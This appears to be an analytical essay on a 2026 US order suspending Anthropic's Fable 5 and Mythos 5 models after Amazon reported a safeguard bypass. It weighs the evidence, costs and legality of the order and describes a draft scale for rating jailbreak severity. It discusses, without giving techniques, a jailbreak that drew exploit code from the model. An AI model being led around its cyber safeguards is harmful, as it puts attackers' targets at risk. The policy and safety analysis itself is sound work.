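Officials had also stopped trusting Anthropic to decide who could use its Mythos models. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

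*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports a more serious suspicion, that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. It cites unnamed sources and doesn't explain the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

The fullest official explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, appeared before a House committee. He said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. He also said the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and didn't need one.

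Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* said the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic did have a written report describing the bypass, and it believed this report was the basis of the order. It described the bypass as narrow, and the flaws Fable 5 had found as minor and already known. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

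One outside expert, Katie Moussouris, has described the Amazon report in public. She runs the consultancy Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic asked for her opinion, and she told The Atlantic that the company isn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers got Fable 5 to do ordinary defensive work, and that getting anything more took several manual steps. She thought nobody could meaningfully fix this without making the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been half right, since Anthropic says a new filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

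The claims differ a good deal in how well other people have confirmed them:

| Claim | Made by | Public support from anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's letter gave no specific reasons | Anthropic | The letter itself, which Bloomberg published |
| The bypass exposed only routine abilities | Anthropic | Moussouris, who read the report |
| Less capable models could do the same | Anthropic | Security experts agree in general, but nobody else has published a retest |
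| The government's evidence was only verbal | Anthropic | None |
| CAISI found the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | None |
| The new filter blocks the technique over 99% of the time | Anthropic | None |
| Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model | Sacks | Reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the bypass was narrow |
| A Chinese-linked group had used the bypass | Unnamed sources | None |

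The support in the third row is broad but indirect. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the order. Moussouris says colleagues who signed had not read the Amazon report, so their signatures are evidence of how defenders use these tools, not of what this bypass did. CyberScoop found that older, open-source and Chinese models already had the abilities described in the reports the government relied on.

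### Ordinary outputs, unusual model

Anthropic and the government used different baselines. Anthropic compared what Amazon had obtained from Fable 5 with what anyone could obtain from a competitor's model, and by that measure the bypass added almost nothing. Officials were considering what else the safeguards were blocking. An official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. Anthropic largely agrees about Mythos's relative ability, saying that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model.

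Both sides could therefore be right, because an unusual model had produced ordinary outputs. The order made sense only if one narrow bypass was a sign that attackers could soon reach the model's other capabilities.

The bypass was probably only weak evidence of poor safeguards, because testers find narrow bypasses in well-protected models too. In an invented example, officials start with a 4% chance that Fable 5's safeguards are weak enough to let attackers use its full hacking ability. Testers find a narrow bypass within days in 90% of models with weak safeguards, but also in 60% of models with strong safeguards. Later tests show that the bypass reached only routine abilities, a result that would occur with 20% of the weakly protected models and 90% of the strongly protected ones. Attackers with the full ability would do $200 million of damage a day, and a shutdown would prevent all of it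 at a cost of $10 million a day.

| What officials know | Chance that the safeguards are weak | Expected damage per day | Is a shutdown worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4% | $8 million | No |
| Amazon found a bypass | 5.9% | $11.8 million | Yes |
| It reached only routine abilities | 1.4% | $2.7 million | No |

On these numbers, the order is right on the first day but wrong once the tests are done. This result depends heavily on the starting figure. If officials had started at 8%, they should have objected to the release before Amazon reported anything. Anthropic says the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so officials had a chance to object.

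### The case for acting first

On the afternoon of 12 June, officials knew that Anthropic had considered an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only because of its safeguards. Within two days of the launch, another company had reported a way around those safeguards. That company had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate the problem.

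Officials did not yet know how far the bypass went. Anthropic and the government took about two weeks to find out, and an attacker might have needed only hours. The government could let Anthropic switch a closed model back on at any time, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank. If officials also had even thin intelligence about Chinese use, waiting for a full evaluation would have looked reckless.

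Amodei himself had argued that month that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* strongly criticizes the administration but accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

### The case that it was disproportionate

Every leading model has bypasses. Anthropic argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases. The rule would also have applied to models already on sale, but the government took no action against them.

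The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It barred foreigners, so its terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5. It also covered Mythos 5, whose trusted users already had fewer safeguards to get around. The dispute over the partner list better explains why Mythos 5 was included, but the government could have dealt with that dispute by naming the partners it wanted removed.

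There were also milder ways to handle Fable 5. Anthropic can adjust how widely its filters block, so it could probably have refused almost all security-related requests for a few days while leaving the rest of the model running. Neither side's public account mentions such an offer. Sacks's complaint that Anthropic wouldn't fix the problem is also weaker if the company had only 90 minutes to do so, as a source familiar with it says. The eventual fix took more than two weeks.

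Much of the harm fell on defenders. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and most foreign partners lost it for longer, while attackers could still use every other model. A British MP said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. French politicians took the shutdown as proof that countries shouldn't depend on American AI. Some of the damage will outlast the order. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", and the next company to find a bypass in a partner's model may hesitate to tell an official.

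The government's motives are in doubt too. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and the defence secretary celebrated the order. Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were connected. A grudge wouldn't make the risk smaller, but the possibility of one is a good reason to want evidence from outside the government.

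Even the legal basis is uncertain. Rozenshtein considers it plausible. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, is more skeptical, because someone who queries a model over the internet never receives the model itself. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to every foreigner. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order on similar grounds.

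On the public evidence, a pause of a few days was defensible, but keeping both models off for the rest of the month wasn't. The letter's biggest fault was that it applied "until further notice", without telling Anthropic what would satisfy the government. An order that expired after a week would have made officials reconsider once they had better evidence.

### A scale for bypasses

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how bad a bypass was. After the order, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, has five levels: informational, low, medium, high and critical. Each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a bypass on four questions and add up the scores:

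1. Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools he already has?
2. Breadth: on how many kinds of target or task does it work? A bypass that works on only one flaw scores zero.
3. Ease of weaponisation: how little work does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
4. Discoverability: how easily could an attacker learn the technique? One that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero.

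Assessors can raise the resulting level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is rated informational, however easy it is to use.

Capability gain measures uplift, so it changes with the baseline. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. No other tool could find it then, so a bypass that let a model do so would have scored high. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same bypass would score zero.

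By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would also score zero on capability gain and so be rated at the lowest level. That would have been useful to know on 12 June, but it wouldn't have ended the argument, because the scale rates what a bypass has been shown to do and officials were worried about what this one implied for the other safeguards. The first question also uses a post-AI baseline, so the same bypass will score lower as competitors' models improve, even if the total danger grows.

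The companies drafting the scale also have an interest in low scores, so independent assessors should do the scoring, or at least check it. The scale is still an improvement on "serious" and "narrow", because two people who disagree can find out which of the four answers they disagree about. But it doesn't settle the dispute over the order, which was about the level of risk at which a government should withdraw a model.

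### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a much less restrictive process. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the earlier order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The agencies would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered". They would also design a framework for developers to voluntarily submit covered models for review before release.

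The government would get up to 30 days with a model. A rejected draft from May had allowed 90, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is enough for hacking tests that finish in hours, but too short for laboratory trials like Active Site's, which took eight weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that a voluntary scheme will also leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

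The executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but OpenAI's next release made that harder to believe. On 26 June the company launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Even Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, now warned against restricting access, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

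A staged release is more proportionate than a withdrawal. The 12-day staged release interrupted nobody's work and gave testers time to find problems before the public had the model. If Fable 5 had started the same way, Amazon might have found the bypass during the limited stage.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress made the best-known argument that all this amounts to licensing, as a guest author for Lawfare, a website on national-security law. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) complains that the administration still hadn't released its framework in October, although it had reportedly finished it in early August. In his earlier article for the think tank, he argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. A company that has watched the government shut down a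 competitor's product will find it hard to refuse a request.

The strongest evidence for this comes from officials. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit their models if they didn't follow the voluntary path. Two cases in one month are a short record, and the government used legal force in only one, but "licensing" is a fair word for the position of the largest developers. That doesn't make licensing a bad idea. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe models, and Conner's main objection is to a system with secret rules and no basis in statute.

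### Judging a decision on secret evidence

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working bypass would help attackers and publishing intelligence could expose its source. But secrecy also protects weak decisions, because people outside the government can't tell whether the evidence officials withhold is strong or thin.

If officials had held solid proof that foreign hackers were using Fable 5 for major attacks, they would probably have demanded more than a filter against one technique before letting the model return worldwide. The final terms fit better with a bypass of uncertain reach, and the continued restriction on Mythos 5 suggests that officials no longer trusted the partner list. This is only an inference. The government may have had strong evidence that turned out to be wrong, and then both imposing the order and lifting it would have been reasonable.

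A better process would let someone outside the agency see the evidence when the agency issues an order. The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI do the safety reviews and that the export-control bureau restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. For an emergency order, the government would have to produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", send it to the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours, and renew the order with new evidence after 30 days or let it lapse.

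The 48-hour rule is the most useful of these, because members of Congress could have questioned the evidence while the models were still off. The 30-day limit would have made no difference to an order that lasted 18 days. Requiring ongoing harm is too strict, because the government could then act only after the first attack. "A serious and immediate risk" would be a better standard.

Much of the reasoning could be public anyway. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple rule, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether the government will review their model. Without describing the bypass, Lutnick could have said in June which kind of attack he feared, which models he had compared Fable 5 with, why a wider filter wasn't enough, and what Anthropic had to show to get the order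 lifted.
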